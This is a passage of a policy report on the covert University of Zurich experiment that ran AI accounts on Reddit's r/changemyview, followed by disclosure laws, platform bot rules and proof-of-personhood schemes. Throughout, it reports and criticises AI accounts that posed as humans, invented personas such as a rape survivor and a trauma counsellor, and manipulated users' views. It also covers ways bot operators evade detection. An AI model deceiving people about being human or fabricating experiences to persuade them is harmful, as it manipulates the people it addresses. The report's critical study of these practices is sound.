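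The writing instructions had a different flaw. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogged about the CMV Mod Team's announcement, quotes a version that forbade the model to lie about "facts and real events" but allowed it to make up a persona and past experiences. A model could therefore follow the instructions while falsely claiming to be a rape survivor.

### Disclosure and its aftermath

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. According to an article archived in the AI Incident Database, they asked to "debrief" the forum by announcing the experiment to its members. A moderator known as LucidLeviathan recalled that the researchers were "rather surprised" by the negative reaction. They at first refused to apologise or to give up publication.

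The moderators complained to the university. They asked it to advise against publication, review how the study was approved, apologise publicly, strengthen its oversight and require researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before interacting with users. The university replied that it had no legal power to prevent publication. It had formally warned the principal investigator, but it also wrote that the risks were minimal and that suppressing important insights would be disproportionate. The committee that replied for the university had earlier asked for full compliance with the platform's rules.

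Most of the remaining changes came within days of the moderators' announcement on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. The researchers offered a "full and deeply felt apology", decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the dataset.

It is still unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Yet the team had introduced itself to the moderators as University of Zurich researchers, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that a university press officer confirmed the formal warning. Perhaps the lead researcher and the principal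 investigator were different people, or perhaps the warning went to someone who had already left. Either way, the researchers could keep citing the approval after the university had lost most of its authority over the person running the study. The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, because she first had to determine whether to investigate the university or individuals.

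The only formal sanction on record is the warning. The university also promised an internal investigation and a stricter review process that would include coordinating with online communities before experiments. It does not appear to have published the investigation's outcome or the text of any new rule. Reddit does not appear to have announced what became of its legal demands either.

### The case for doing it without consent

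The researchers' defence, pieced together from their draft and their replies on Reddit, runs as follows:

1. Malicious operators could use persuasive AI to manipulate public opinion, which is a grave risk.
2. Only a field study on a real forum can show how persuasive AI is there.
3. Such a study fails if the participants know about the AI.
4. This study would do them little harm.
5. It was therefore right to run it without consent, even against the forum's rules.

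Hardly anyone involved disputes the danger. The moderator Logan MacGregor told Ho that the researchers were "right about the existential challenges of AI". A grave danger makes the subject worth studying, but it does not show that a particular study would reduce the danger. A count of deltas suggests that AI accounts can persuade people on one forum, though it gives that forum little help in finding them.

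The argument for field data is stronger than the moderators acknowledged. They replied that researchers had already studied AI persuasion extensively, and that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. But a test on old threads can't show whether the people who wrote the original posts would have changed their minds, because they never see the AI's replies. In Tech Policy Press, *Experiments are the best kind of transparency* argues that the most reliable answers about what platforms do to society come from experiments on the platforms themselves, with real users.

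There is now direct evidence that artificial settings can mislead. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. The Zurich researchers were therefore right to doubt that a paid conversation shows what happens in ordinary life. But Kalla's experiment doesn't replace theirs, which studied an unsuspecting forum, because Kalla's participants were assigned to use a chatbot and could tell they were talking to one. Only its aim was hidden from them.

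A field study also has to be able to answer its question, because the value of knowledge it can't produce doesn't excuse deceiving people. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the canton of Vaud, put the general point to Swissinfo as "Bad science is bad ethics". The Zurich experiment had no human control group, and Willison adds that its AI accounts could invent life stories while honest users could not. The result might show only that debaters who fabricate experiences do better than those who don't, whether a person or an AI writes the text.

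The claim that disclosure would have ruined the study fails to distinguish between several kinds of disclosure. Labeling every comment would have changed what the study measured, but the researchers could have told the moderators in confidence without affecting any poster. The obstacle was that the moderators would have refused, as they later confirmed. A commenter at Retraction Watch objected that "They will say no" is never an acceptable reason for not asking. This seems right, because otherwise researchers would need permission only from people who would give it.

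The researchers could also have asked the whole forum to consent to a type of study without revealing the details. The same commenter takes this idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, who discusses how a society can accept secret war plans in general without approving each one. Users might have agreed that some AI accounts could appear during the next year. Such a warning would have weakened the results by making people suspicious of everyone, but most of the design would have stayed the same.

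On harm, the researchers pointed out that their accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that averages 7,000, and that a person had reviewed each one. But that share, about 0.2% at most, is a poor measure of the effect on the people who received the comments, because the accounts replied directly to the people who started about 1,500 discussions. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that manipulating people without consent could be "low risk" and cited the reaction on Reddit as proof of harm. That reaction shows distress at learning about the deception, not at the comments themselves. But the researchers had always planned to reveal the deception, so they should have counted this distress among the study's likely effects.

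Neither side measured how the comments affected readers. The university's "minimal" was a judgement, which the personas make doubtful. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, though she admits that as a reviewer she might not have foreseen that persona. A committee should ask for the instructions given to the models, because reading them could allow it to foresee such personas.

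Consent from individual subjects would not cover other harms, because subjects can accept risks to themselves but not to everyone else who uses the forum. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias list harms to the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated, to the forum's ability to host civil debate, and to public trust in science. They add that companies have used earlier scandals as an excuse to restrict research in the public interest while continuing to experiment on their own users.

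The argument therefore fails even if AI persuasion is as dangerous as the researchers feared, because they had neither a sound comparison nor a good reason not to ask the moderators. 404 Media reported that the team also said human review let the study honour the spirit of the forum's rule against AI, but approving invented life stories did nothing to keep the forum a place for people to talk to each other.

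### Publishing and reusing the results

What should happen to the results is a separate question from whether the researchers should have run the study. The moderators opposed publication because it would encourage others to intrude on communities in the same way. Researchers build careers on papers, so losing one is a deterrent, and probably a much stronger one than a warning from a former employer.

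The university argued that important findings would be lost, but that argument would be stronger if the findings were better. The draft had already circulated, and news reports still carry its "three to six times" claim, but nobody can check it against a full paper. Withholding a paper punishes its authors but also protects them from detailed criticism. It seems better for journals to refuse such a paper while the researchers, or their institution, release the methods and enough anonymised data for others to test the claims.

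Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed analysed. They argue that ignoring such episodes does nothing to reduce the risk, and that their work needed no ethics review because it covers public, non-human posts without identifying information about any person. Their justification is mostly good, since the moderators chose to release the comments, the analysis involved no interaction with users, and the people who ran the experiment gained nothing. But they rule out identifying information too quickly. The AI accounts were answering real people and sometimes quoted them, so the archive contains traces of what those people wrote, and a search engine may lead back to the thread. The users also never had the chance to withdraw, which Hurst regards as part of a debriefing.

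### Facebook, Koko and paid volunteers

In 2014 Facebook researchers and academic colleagues published an experiment on nearly 700,000 users. For a week in January 2012 they had reduced the number of positive or negative posts from friends in users' news feeds, then measured the emotional words those users wrote. The effect was tiny. The researchers had not asked for consent beyond the general terms users accepted on joining, and they did not debrief them. In *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) conclude that people objected less to the effects than to the unequal relationship between the experimenters and their subjects.

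Facebook had a defence that the Zurich team lacked, because it was going to filter people's feeds whether or not it ran an experiment. A post from the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) introduces an op-ed, written with Christopher Chabris, which argues that testing a change on some people without consent can be more ethical than imposing it on everyone based on intuition. The author calls our tendency to feel otherwise the "A/B illusion". Facebook's experiment could at least show what the filtering did. The Zurich researchers created the exposure in order to study it, since no one else was going to post their comments.

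Koko, a service on which people exchange messages of emotional support, was criticized in January 2023 after its co-founder Rob Morris announced that GPT-3 had helped write messages to about 4,000 people, with human helpers supervising. Recipients rated these messages more highly than purely human ones, but Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped. He later said that readers had misunderstood him and that the service had not hidden the AI's role. Accounts conflict on how much recipients knew at the time. If they did not know, this is in one respect the worst of these cases, because people in distress had come for support rather than for an argument. But the human helpers could endorse what they sent, so some of the messages were closer to assisted writing than to an AI participant.

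A milder experiment began on Reddit in April 2025, the month the Zurich study came to light. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to users of 12 general-interest forums, either from an account that looked human or from one that announced it was a bot. The same automated procedure ran both accounts. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or said that the award came from a lottery, but the researchers had assigned these reasons at random. The London School of Economics approved the study. Across 2,442 cases, including a control group, awards did not make people more active.

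The messages were templates, so the human-looking account was an old-fashioned bot, not an undisclosed AI participant. The researchers also screened out sensitive subjects and decided against collecting more data because users seemed to gain nothing from the awards. The risk was far lower than on r/changemyview. Their debriefing plan is harder to defend. They intended to announce the experiment in one public Reddit post when the study was published, arguing that users contacted individually would hardly remember the award. But they had already sent most of these users a private message and could have sent another within days. Their ethics discussion covers consent, access to Reddit's software and deception, but not permission from the forums' moderators.

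Yan and colleagues also hid from people that some members of their experimental groups were AI, but their experiments have attracted far less anger. The table compares the cases on the points that seem to matter.

| Study | Prior agreement to take part | Vulnerability | Debriefing | Community rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | General terms of use only | Ordinary users, whatever their state of mind | None | The platform took part |
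| Koko, announced 2023 | Disputed | People seeking emotional support | Founder's public posts | The service ran it |
| r/changemyview, 2024–25 | None | Some discussions of abuse and trauma | Moderators' post, six weeks after they learned of it | Broke an explicit ban |
| Oda and colleagues, 2025–26 | None | Sensitive subjects screened out | One public post, planned for publication | Moderators' permission not discussed |
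| Yan and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, without knowing about the AI | Harmless group tasks | At the end of the session | No existing community |

Prior agreement is most of what justifies the deception in Yan and colleagues' study. Participants did not know everything they were agreeing to, but they had set aside the time, could leave, and were still there when the researchers were ready to explain. There was also no existing community that could lose its members' trust afterwards. Agreement isn't enough for people in distress, because a volunteer who came for help may not be able to shrug off the news that a machine provided it.

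Community rules can matter even when nobody is vulnerable. Sen and colleagues compare the Zurich study with one in which University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel project to test its code review. Although the maintainers were experts and the subject was software, they had reason to object because the researchers had used unpaid reviewers' time and good faith without asking.

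### Other ways to find out

Researchers can learn a good deal without deceiving a forum, though each alternative leaves something out.

The cheapest studies use archived threads. A model writes replies to old posts, and raters compare them with the human replies. This shows which arguments strangers find convincing, but the people in the thread can't reply or change their minds. Using archived posts also raises questions of consent. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned an ethics review board or anything similar.

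Consenting participants make proper comparisons possible. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaded more, and raised nearly three times as much real money for Save the Children as the canvassers did. This is much better evidence than deltas of how AI compares with skilled humans, and the donations measure what people did, not only what they said. The evidence did not exist when the Zurich team planned its study, so the team can't be blamed for not using it. Such experiments still can't show whether people would stop to read an AI's comment on a forum, or what happens to a community over months. In some of them, such as the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants also accept real risks.

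Simulated forums, such as the one He and colleagues filled with language-model agents, put nobody at risk, but researchers can't use them to measure how people respond. A researcher could instead invite people to a new forum whose rules allow covert AI accounts, but few people might come, as the commenter at Retraction Watch pointed out. An established forum is valuable to researchers because volunteers have spent years making it work, which is a good reason to ask them first.

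Some researchers have tried partial disclosure on existing forums. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes bots that joined Reddit communities of conspiracy believers. The researchers feared that people who distrust scientists would reject an openly scientific account, so they stated in each account's profile, but not in its comments, that it was a research bot. They concede that some members may not have realised the accounts were bots.

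Getting permission from moderators would preserve the most realism. r/changemyview's moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, and they keep a list of studies the forum has taken part in. But they refuse covert manipulation, so some experiments would never happen there. Communities that agreed might also be unusually trusting or well run, so the results might not hold for others. Both limits mean a loss of knowledge, which medical researchers also accept when patients decline to join a trial.

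### Consent from a community

Hurst compares moderators to a school's administration. A researcher who wants to study pupils asks the school first, because it has taken on the duty of protecting them, and the same reasoning applies to the volunteers who write and enforce a forum's rules. But a school's permission doesn't normally replace that of the pupils and their parents. Likewise, moderators can let researchers into a forum, but they can't agree to deception on behalf of 3.8 million subscribers, most of whom did not choose them.

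Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* proposes involving users more directly, through citizen juries, community advisory boards and workshops where they help design a study. In a survey behind the proposal, nearly 40% of users valued transparency above every other feature of an experiment, including its purpose and its effects. Many were troubled by researchers deploying bots or sending private messages. A jury would take weeks and cost money, which would be excessive for a study of upvotes. Sen and colleagues suggest that public engagement should grow with the risk, a sensible rule taken from medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They would also have researchers document their failed attempts to use other methods, so that a committee can check the claim that there was no alternative.

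A workable minimum for a covert AI study might be permission from the moderators, a general notice to members some weeks ahead, a way to opt out, and, soon after each exchange, a private message to each person affected. The notice would make the study somewhat less realistic, but it would let members object before the study instead of after it.

The drawback of giving moderators a veto is that the people who run a forum devoted to harassment or medical fraud will not welcome researchers, and may be spreading the falsehoods themselves. Researchers can still observe such forums without taking part, which is enough for most purposes. If they want to intervene covertly, an independent body with the power to refuse should decide, and it should hear from people who use the forum or are harmed by what happens there. The Zurich committee had no power to refuse, and no one from r/changemyview took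 part in its review.

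## Disclosure rules and proof that an account is human

Research ethics binds only researchers. A marketer or hobbyist who runs the same kind of accounts has to follow only the law and the platform's rules, and these differ in what they require. A duty to disclose can be strict or nearly empty, depending on how its drafters settle these points:

1. Who must disclose. This could be the company that makes the AI system, the operator who uses it, or the platform that hosts the account.
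2. Who must be told. A mark that only software can read does not inform the people in a thread.
3. When they must be told. The deadline could be the first reply or months later.
4. How much AI involvement triggers the duty. A rule that covers spelling correction would put a label on half the internet.
5. Who enforces it, and with what evidence and penalties.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or if the system is one of some that the law authorises for fighting crime. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the notice must be clear and must come by the first interaction. The duty doesn't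 cover automation that isn't AI, such as simple scripted bots.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, caused some confusion by postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the package delayed only one part of Article 50. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in a form that software can detect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

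Marking AI-generated text does little for forum readers. A mark in a file's metadata disappears when someone pastes the text into a comment box. A statistical pattern in the choice of words survives pasting, but it is hard to detect in a short comment, and rewriting can remove it.

The duty to inform people directly is more useful here. The European Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026, and the law firm William Fry reports that they list bots on social networks as an example of systems covered by this duty. Under the draft guidelines, as Conventus Law describes them, if a provider can't reliably tell whether an agent will interact with people, the agent must identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. The final version is largely consistent with the draft, according to the compliance company TrustArc. The guidelines aren't binding, but they set a sensible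 default for agents whose operators never thought about disclosure. An agent that submits code to a GitHub project, as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test, will foreseeably interact with a human maintainer.

The main weakness is that this duty falls on providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Someone who only uses a finished system is a "deployer", with narrower duties. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Addleshaw Goddard notes that people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers. A hobbyist who buys an agent and tells it to pose as a nurse may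 therefore not breach Article 50, unless they modify the agent extensively enough to become a provider.

The r/changemyview experiment ended more than a year before Article 50 applied. If the researchers repeated it now, they would probably count as providers, because they assembled the system and put it into service themselves. Working from Switzerland wouldn't exempt them, since the European Commission says that the Act covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their system's output.

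The Zurich team could argue that their system didn't interact with people directly, because a researcher reviewed each comment. Direct communication is one of four conditions for the disclosure duty listed by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. This argument seems weak, since the reviewer could veto a comment but didn't take part in the conversation. A better defence is that the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, though it is unclear whether that exemption covers an experiment on an unsuspecting public. If it does, a marketer using identical software would have to disclose it but the Zurich team would not, and only research ethics would protect the forum.

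### California's bot law and SB 1159

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies to the person who uses the bot, which is the right target for undisclosed AI participants. But it prohibits very little. A user violates it only if they intend to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, and do so to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to promote a sale or influence a vote in an election. Users who clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot are not liable. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends mainly on public prosecutors using the state's general unfair competition law.

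The law would not have covered the Zurich accounts, because they weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election. The researchers could also have disputed that the accounts were bots, which the law defines as accounts whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An operator who approves each post can make the same argument. The law better fits fully automated accounts that recommend supplements on Reddit.

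Free-speech concerns help explain why the law is narrow. An earlier draft would have required platforms to investigate reported bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that real people might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human, and legislators dropped the requirement.

California's governor signed SB 1159, Christopher Cabaldon's bill on AI and public comment, into law on 30 September 2026. Nobody voted against it on the floor of either house, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from "person", "member of the public" and similar terms in seven California laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and the environment. A separate section forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. Most California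 laws take effect the January after they are signed.

People may still use AI to help them take part, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This protects someone who drafts a letter with a chatbot because their English is poor, but probably not the user of a service like the British one that sends an objection to every housing project under review.

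The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that many local governments supported the bill. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed it, arguing that it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The exception for personal use, which the committee proposed to make explicit, deals with part of the first complaint. The second still has force because the ban applies to a firm that signs letters with other people's names only if the firm used AI. A firm that filled in templates, as the lead generators did in the net neutrality case, would have to be pursued under other laws. The section also includes no penalty. Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to look for AI, but the state law that sets the standard for such tools was written for images, video and audio, so they may be little help with emails.

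Max Weiss would probably have broken the law if he had sent his invented comments to a California agency after it took effect. The Zurich accounts would not have broken it, because they posted only to other Reddit users.

Other recent chatbot laws mostly concern services that people choose to use. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. The law is aimed at apps that offer company and is poorly suited to an AI account that joins a Reddit thread to argue about teachers' pay.

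### China's labelling rules

China divides responsibility for labeling AI-generated content among AI companies, platforms and users. Under rules in force since September 2025, AI services must add visible labels to much of what they generate and put hidden labels in the file's metadata. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and label the post as AI-generated if they find a hidden label. If there is no hidden label but the user has declared the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds neither but detects other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

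China's labeling rules come closest to what forum readers need, since the person who posts AI text must declare it and other users see the label. The rules don't apply to Reddit, which is blocked in China, but someone who posted the Zurich comments on a Chinese forum would have had to declare them. An operator who wants to deceive readers won't declare anything, and pasted text has no metadata to check. The only remaining safeguard is the "suspected" label, which depends on software that wrongly flags many people when AI posts are rare. The rules are also easier to accept for someone who trusts the authorities that enforce them, including China's internet regulator and police.

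| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Would it have covered the Zurich accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider of the AI system | Direct interaction with people, unless AI is obvious | No, too early; today it depends on the research exemption |
| California's bot law | Person using the bot | Deception to promote a sale or influence a vote | No |
| California's SB 1159 | Anyone using AI to fake a person's participation | Contact with a California government agency | No |
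| China's labelling rules | AI services, platforms and users | Publishing AI-generated content | Not on Reddit; yes on a Chinese forum |

### What platforms require

Platforms can act faster than prosecutors, and they hold the records that show who runs an account. Their rules usually treat automated accounts separately from AI-written text, which a person can post by hand.

| Platform | Automated accounts | AI-written text |
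|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Permitted ones carry an "[App]" label | Allowed, unless a community bans it |
| X | Developer rules require bots to say what they are and who is responsible | No general duty to label it |
| Meta's Facebook and Instagram | Fake accounts and coordinated deception banned | Labels are for realistic images, video and audio |
| English Wikipedia | Bots need approval and a separate account | Editors may strike or collapse discussion comments that are obviously AI-generated |
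| Stack Overflow | No exception for automated answers | Banned in December 2022, including AI rewording |

Meta introduced its labels out of concern about faked footage. It doesn't require a label on an invented life story in plain text, although such a story can mislead a support group more than a retouched photograph would. Wikipedia is more careful about text, and its rule on discussions distinguishes comments that an AI generated from comments that it only refined, much like this report's test of authorship. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, prohibits even using AI to reword a post, which makes its rule simpler to state but harder on people who are unsure of their English.

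Enforcing a ban on AI text also requires someone to recognise it. In 2023 the company behind Stack Overflow told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most posts they suspected were AI-generated, because it thought moderators were wrongly punishing real users. Many moderators went on strike for about two months. The company was right to worry about false accusations, but a ban that moderators can rarely enforce gives readers little protection.

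Reddit leaves most disclosure rules to its communities, whose moderators have to enforce local bans such as r/changemyview's. Bloomberg reports that community moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025.

Reddit lets users hide their posting history, which has made moderators' job harder. PPC Land (2026) reports that moderators have seen bot farms use this feature to avoid detection. But people can also have good reasons to hide their history, for example if they post about an illness in one forum and look for work in another.

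### Reddit's checks on suspected accounts

In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to show that a human was behind them. It would check only accounts that looked automated, for instance because of how fast they posted. Accounts that fail may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said the checks would be rare.

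Reddit prefers the least intrusive method, a passkey, which is a login key stored on a device that the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit acknowledges that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. The company is also considering services that scan people's bodies, and treats government documents as a last resort for countries that require them. It has no plans to police AI-written posts that people submit, arguing that bad posts existed before AI and that voting and moderation can deal with them.

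Verifying only suspected accounts makes detection errors less harmful, because a person flagged by mistake touches a sensor instead of losing the account. On a forum of 100,000 accounts, 1% of them AI, the detector from the earlier example would wrongly flag 1,980 people. If one in 20 can't or won't verify, the forum would lose 99 people, compared with 4,950 if it asked everyone to verify.

Reddit has published some results for the policy, but they don't measure the effect of the checks. It reported in July 2026 that its systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as a fall over a year, while *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months. If Chen is right, the checks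 can't explain the fall, since Reddit announced them on 25 March, when the period was nearly over.

The larger figure, 23 million daily spam views, counts views that Reddit says it prevented, according to PPC Land. If they belong to the same 25,000 items, Reddit is assuming that each would have had about 920 views. None of these figures shows how many accounts Reddit asked to verify, how many passed, or how many real people gave up.

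According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), the Zurich accounts would have passed the human-verification check because each had a researcher behind it. That is probably right. A passkey doesn't show that two accounts belong to different people, so one researcher could have verified all 34. But the forum's own ban would still have applied, and the accounts arguably needed an "[App]" label under the new policy because software posted their comments.

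Novaknown points out that Reddit earned $847 million of its $895 million in quarterly revenue from advertising, which it sells on the promise of human conversation. This gives Reddit mixed motives for removing fake accounts. Advertisers will pay less if they think the users are fake, but every removed account makes the site look less busy.

### How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood is a stronger check. It shows that an account belongs to a human who has no other account on the same site, ideally without revealing who that person is. A typical design has three steps.

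1. **Issuing.** An issuer checks that the applicant is a person and hasn't enrolled before. The applicant's phone creates a long random secret, *s*, and runs it through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends only the result, *H*(*s*), which the issuer adds to a public list.
2. **Showing.** When the person joins a site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without giving away anything else. Here the statement is "I know the secret behind one of the entries on this list". The site doesn't learn which entry it is.
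3. **Limiting.** The phone also sends a tag, *H*(*s*, site), which it calculates from the secret and the site's name, and proves that it used the same secret as in the second step. A second account on the same site would produce the same tag, so the site can refuse it.

The tags for two sites look unrelated, so the sites can't use them to discover that they share a user. The issuer can't calculate the tags, because the secret never leaves the user's phone. A banned user can't rejoin a site under a new name, because their tag there would be the same.

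A site can also choose how widely to apply the limit. If Reddit used each forum's name in the calculation instead of the site's name, each person could have one account per forum, with no visible link between the accounts. Someone could then discuss an abusive relationship in one forum and football in another, but couldn't pose as six supporters in the same thread. This is the design's most attractive feature for deliberation, because it makes the number of accounts supporting a position better evidence of how many people support it, without requiring anyone to give their name.

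An anonymous proof that an account is human protects privacy less than it seems to if other parts of the system reveal identifying information. Internet addresses and writing style, for example, can still link accounts. Members of a list with a million entries are also much harder to identify than members of a list with 50.

### Documents, bodies and vouching

The cryptography takes for granted that the issuer has given each person only one credential. Issuers can try to ensure this in several ways.

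Government documents are the most familiar proof that an account is human. The FIDO Alliance reports that Reddit already checks UK users' ages by requiring an identity document or a selfie, submitted through a company called Persona. Governments have spent decades preventing duplicate passports, so a document is good evidence that its holder is a distinct person. But hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. The issuer also learns who has enrolled, even if it can't track them afterwards. And a government that runs influence campaigns can issue documents for as many fake people as it needs, so a global forum would have to decide which states' documents to trust.

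Biometric systems check people's bodies instead of their documents. World ID, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans a person's irises with a device called the Orb and checks whether that person has enrolled before. This works for people without documents, if they can get to a device. It also has to be extremely accurate, because each newcomer is compared with everyone already enrolled. With 10 million people enrolled, even a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison would wrongly turn away about 1% of newcomers. People can't replace their irises if the data leaks. Regulators in Kenya and Spain have at times ordered the project to stop collecting scans.

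In a vouching system, existing members confirm that they know a newcomer to be a real person, so no papers or scanners are needed. This could suit a small community, such as a group of gamers who already know each other well. Its weakness is that fake members can vouch for more fakes. If every member can vouch for five people, an operator with 10 willing accomplices gets 50 false accounts in the first round and another 250 in the second. Limiting who can vouch slows this down, but it also shuts out honest people who know nobody inside. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed pseudonym parties as a way to avoid this problem. Everyone who wants a credential attends one of many gatherings held at the same time, and since nobody can be in two places at once, each person gets only one token. This protects privacy well, but attending is hard for people who are ill, at work or far away.

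### Rented credentials and pasted text

A person with a genuine credential can rent it to an operator. The mathematics doesn't prevent this, and the privacy that protects honest users also hides the deal. But proof of personhood does raise the price of accounts. Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale in November 2026 for about nine cents and accounts from 2022 for 56 cents, so 1,000 new accounts cost around $93. If each account needed a rented credential, and people charged $10 for theirs, 1,000 would cost $10,000. That would hurt a spammer who loses accounts every day, but a state or a well-paid consultancy could easily afford it. At $10 each, the 250 commenting accounts in the French agency's campaign would have cost only $2,500.

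The $10 figure is a guess, and the real price could be much lower. Sites also use phone numbers to make each extra account cost something, but according to Novaknown, a number that passed TikTok's sign-up check cost less than a cent in October 2026, and one that worked for X cost 31 cents. An iris credential should be harder to mass-produce than a phone number, but many people would accept a day's wages for a credential they never use. Issuers can require holders to prove their presence again every month, which makes renting a credential more expensive but also burdens holders who don't rent theirs out.

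Even a perfect credential can't show whether a person or an AI wrote a comment. A verified person can paste in AI text or let an agent post from the account. On survey platforms, participants who had passed identity checks still used ChatGPT to answer questions. A limit of one account per person wouldn't have stopped the Zurich experiment either, because its surviving accounts together posted no more than a single busy user could manage. But the limit would have meant that one ban could end the experiment. It would also have made the experiment more conspicuous, because the same account would have had to pose as a counsellor, a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

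Proof of personhood is therefore a tool against false crowds. It does little against one persuasive impostor.

### People who need anonymity

Huffman defends pseudonyms because they "can create safety, honesty, and participation", PPC Land reports. A well-designed credential preserves pseudonyms in principle, but a woman hiding from a violent husband has to trust that the issuer, the phone and the site all work as described, which she can't check. If she decides not to risk it, the forum loses testimony of the kind that AI accounts imitate.

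The government that issues a dissident's documents may refuse to give her a credential, or may force her to unlock her phone and reveal her tags. An international issuer avoids the risk of refusal but not the risk of a forced search. Any forum that made proof of personhood compulsory would need several kinds of issuer, and each added issuer would give operators another chance to collect duplicate credentials.

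Public agencies that consider verifying commenters, such as the South Coast air district, face a smaller version of the same choice. In Planning Magazine, Kelly Hickler, who advises planners on public engagement, warns that demands for personal data can deter residents who fear leaks, and suggests asking for little more than a ZIP code. Requiring a ZIP code would not stop a determined firm with a database of names and addresses. An agency could get more protection by writing back to a random sample of commenters early enough to follow up on the replies.

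### Which rule to choose

Labelling everything that involves AI is the simplest proposal and probably the worst. So many people use AI for wording that the label would soon become meaningless. Dishonest operators would leave it off, and readers might then trust unlabelled text more than before. Labels also do little to make text less persuasive once people are reading it. They make more sense on AI accounts than on AI text, because they let users decide whether to talk to the account at all.

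Banning AI from particular spaces respects what their members want. It suits r/changemyview and support groups, where much of the value lies in hearing from people, and it makes the rule clear to honest operators. But it burdens members who write with AI help, so communities that adopt a ban would do well to exempt translation and corrections. A ban also doesn't help moderators identify anyone who ignores it.

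Schroeder and colleagues favour acting on coordination and provenance rather than on what messages say. Platforms would continuously monitor traffic for accounts that behave too much alike, and outsiders would audit the monitoring. A great advantage is that nobody has to decide which opinions are true. They also propose optional "AI shields", which would let users hide or down-rank posts that probably come from a swarm. They recognise that platforms may not want to remove accounts that inflate their engagement figures, and that governments could abuse a legal mandate to punish platforms they dislike. They would therefore put financial pressure on platforms, for example by cutting those that don't comply out of advertising markets or app stores. That depends on a few advertising and app-store companies being willing to act, and these companies have political interests too.

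Looking only for coordination between accounts would miss a single account with an invented biography. A disclosure law would help most with such accounts, and the best one would combine parts of several existing laws. It would bind the operator, as California's bot law does, but would not be limited to sales and elections. It would apply when an AI supplies the substance of what an account says and other people would take the author for a person, even if a human approves the posts. It would require a notice by the first interaction, as the EU does, where readers of the thread will see it. Fake names on letters to officials would be illegal whether or not the sender used AI.

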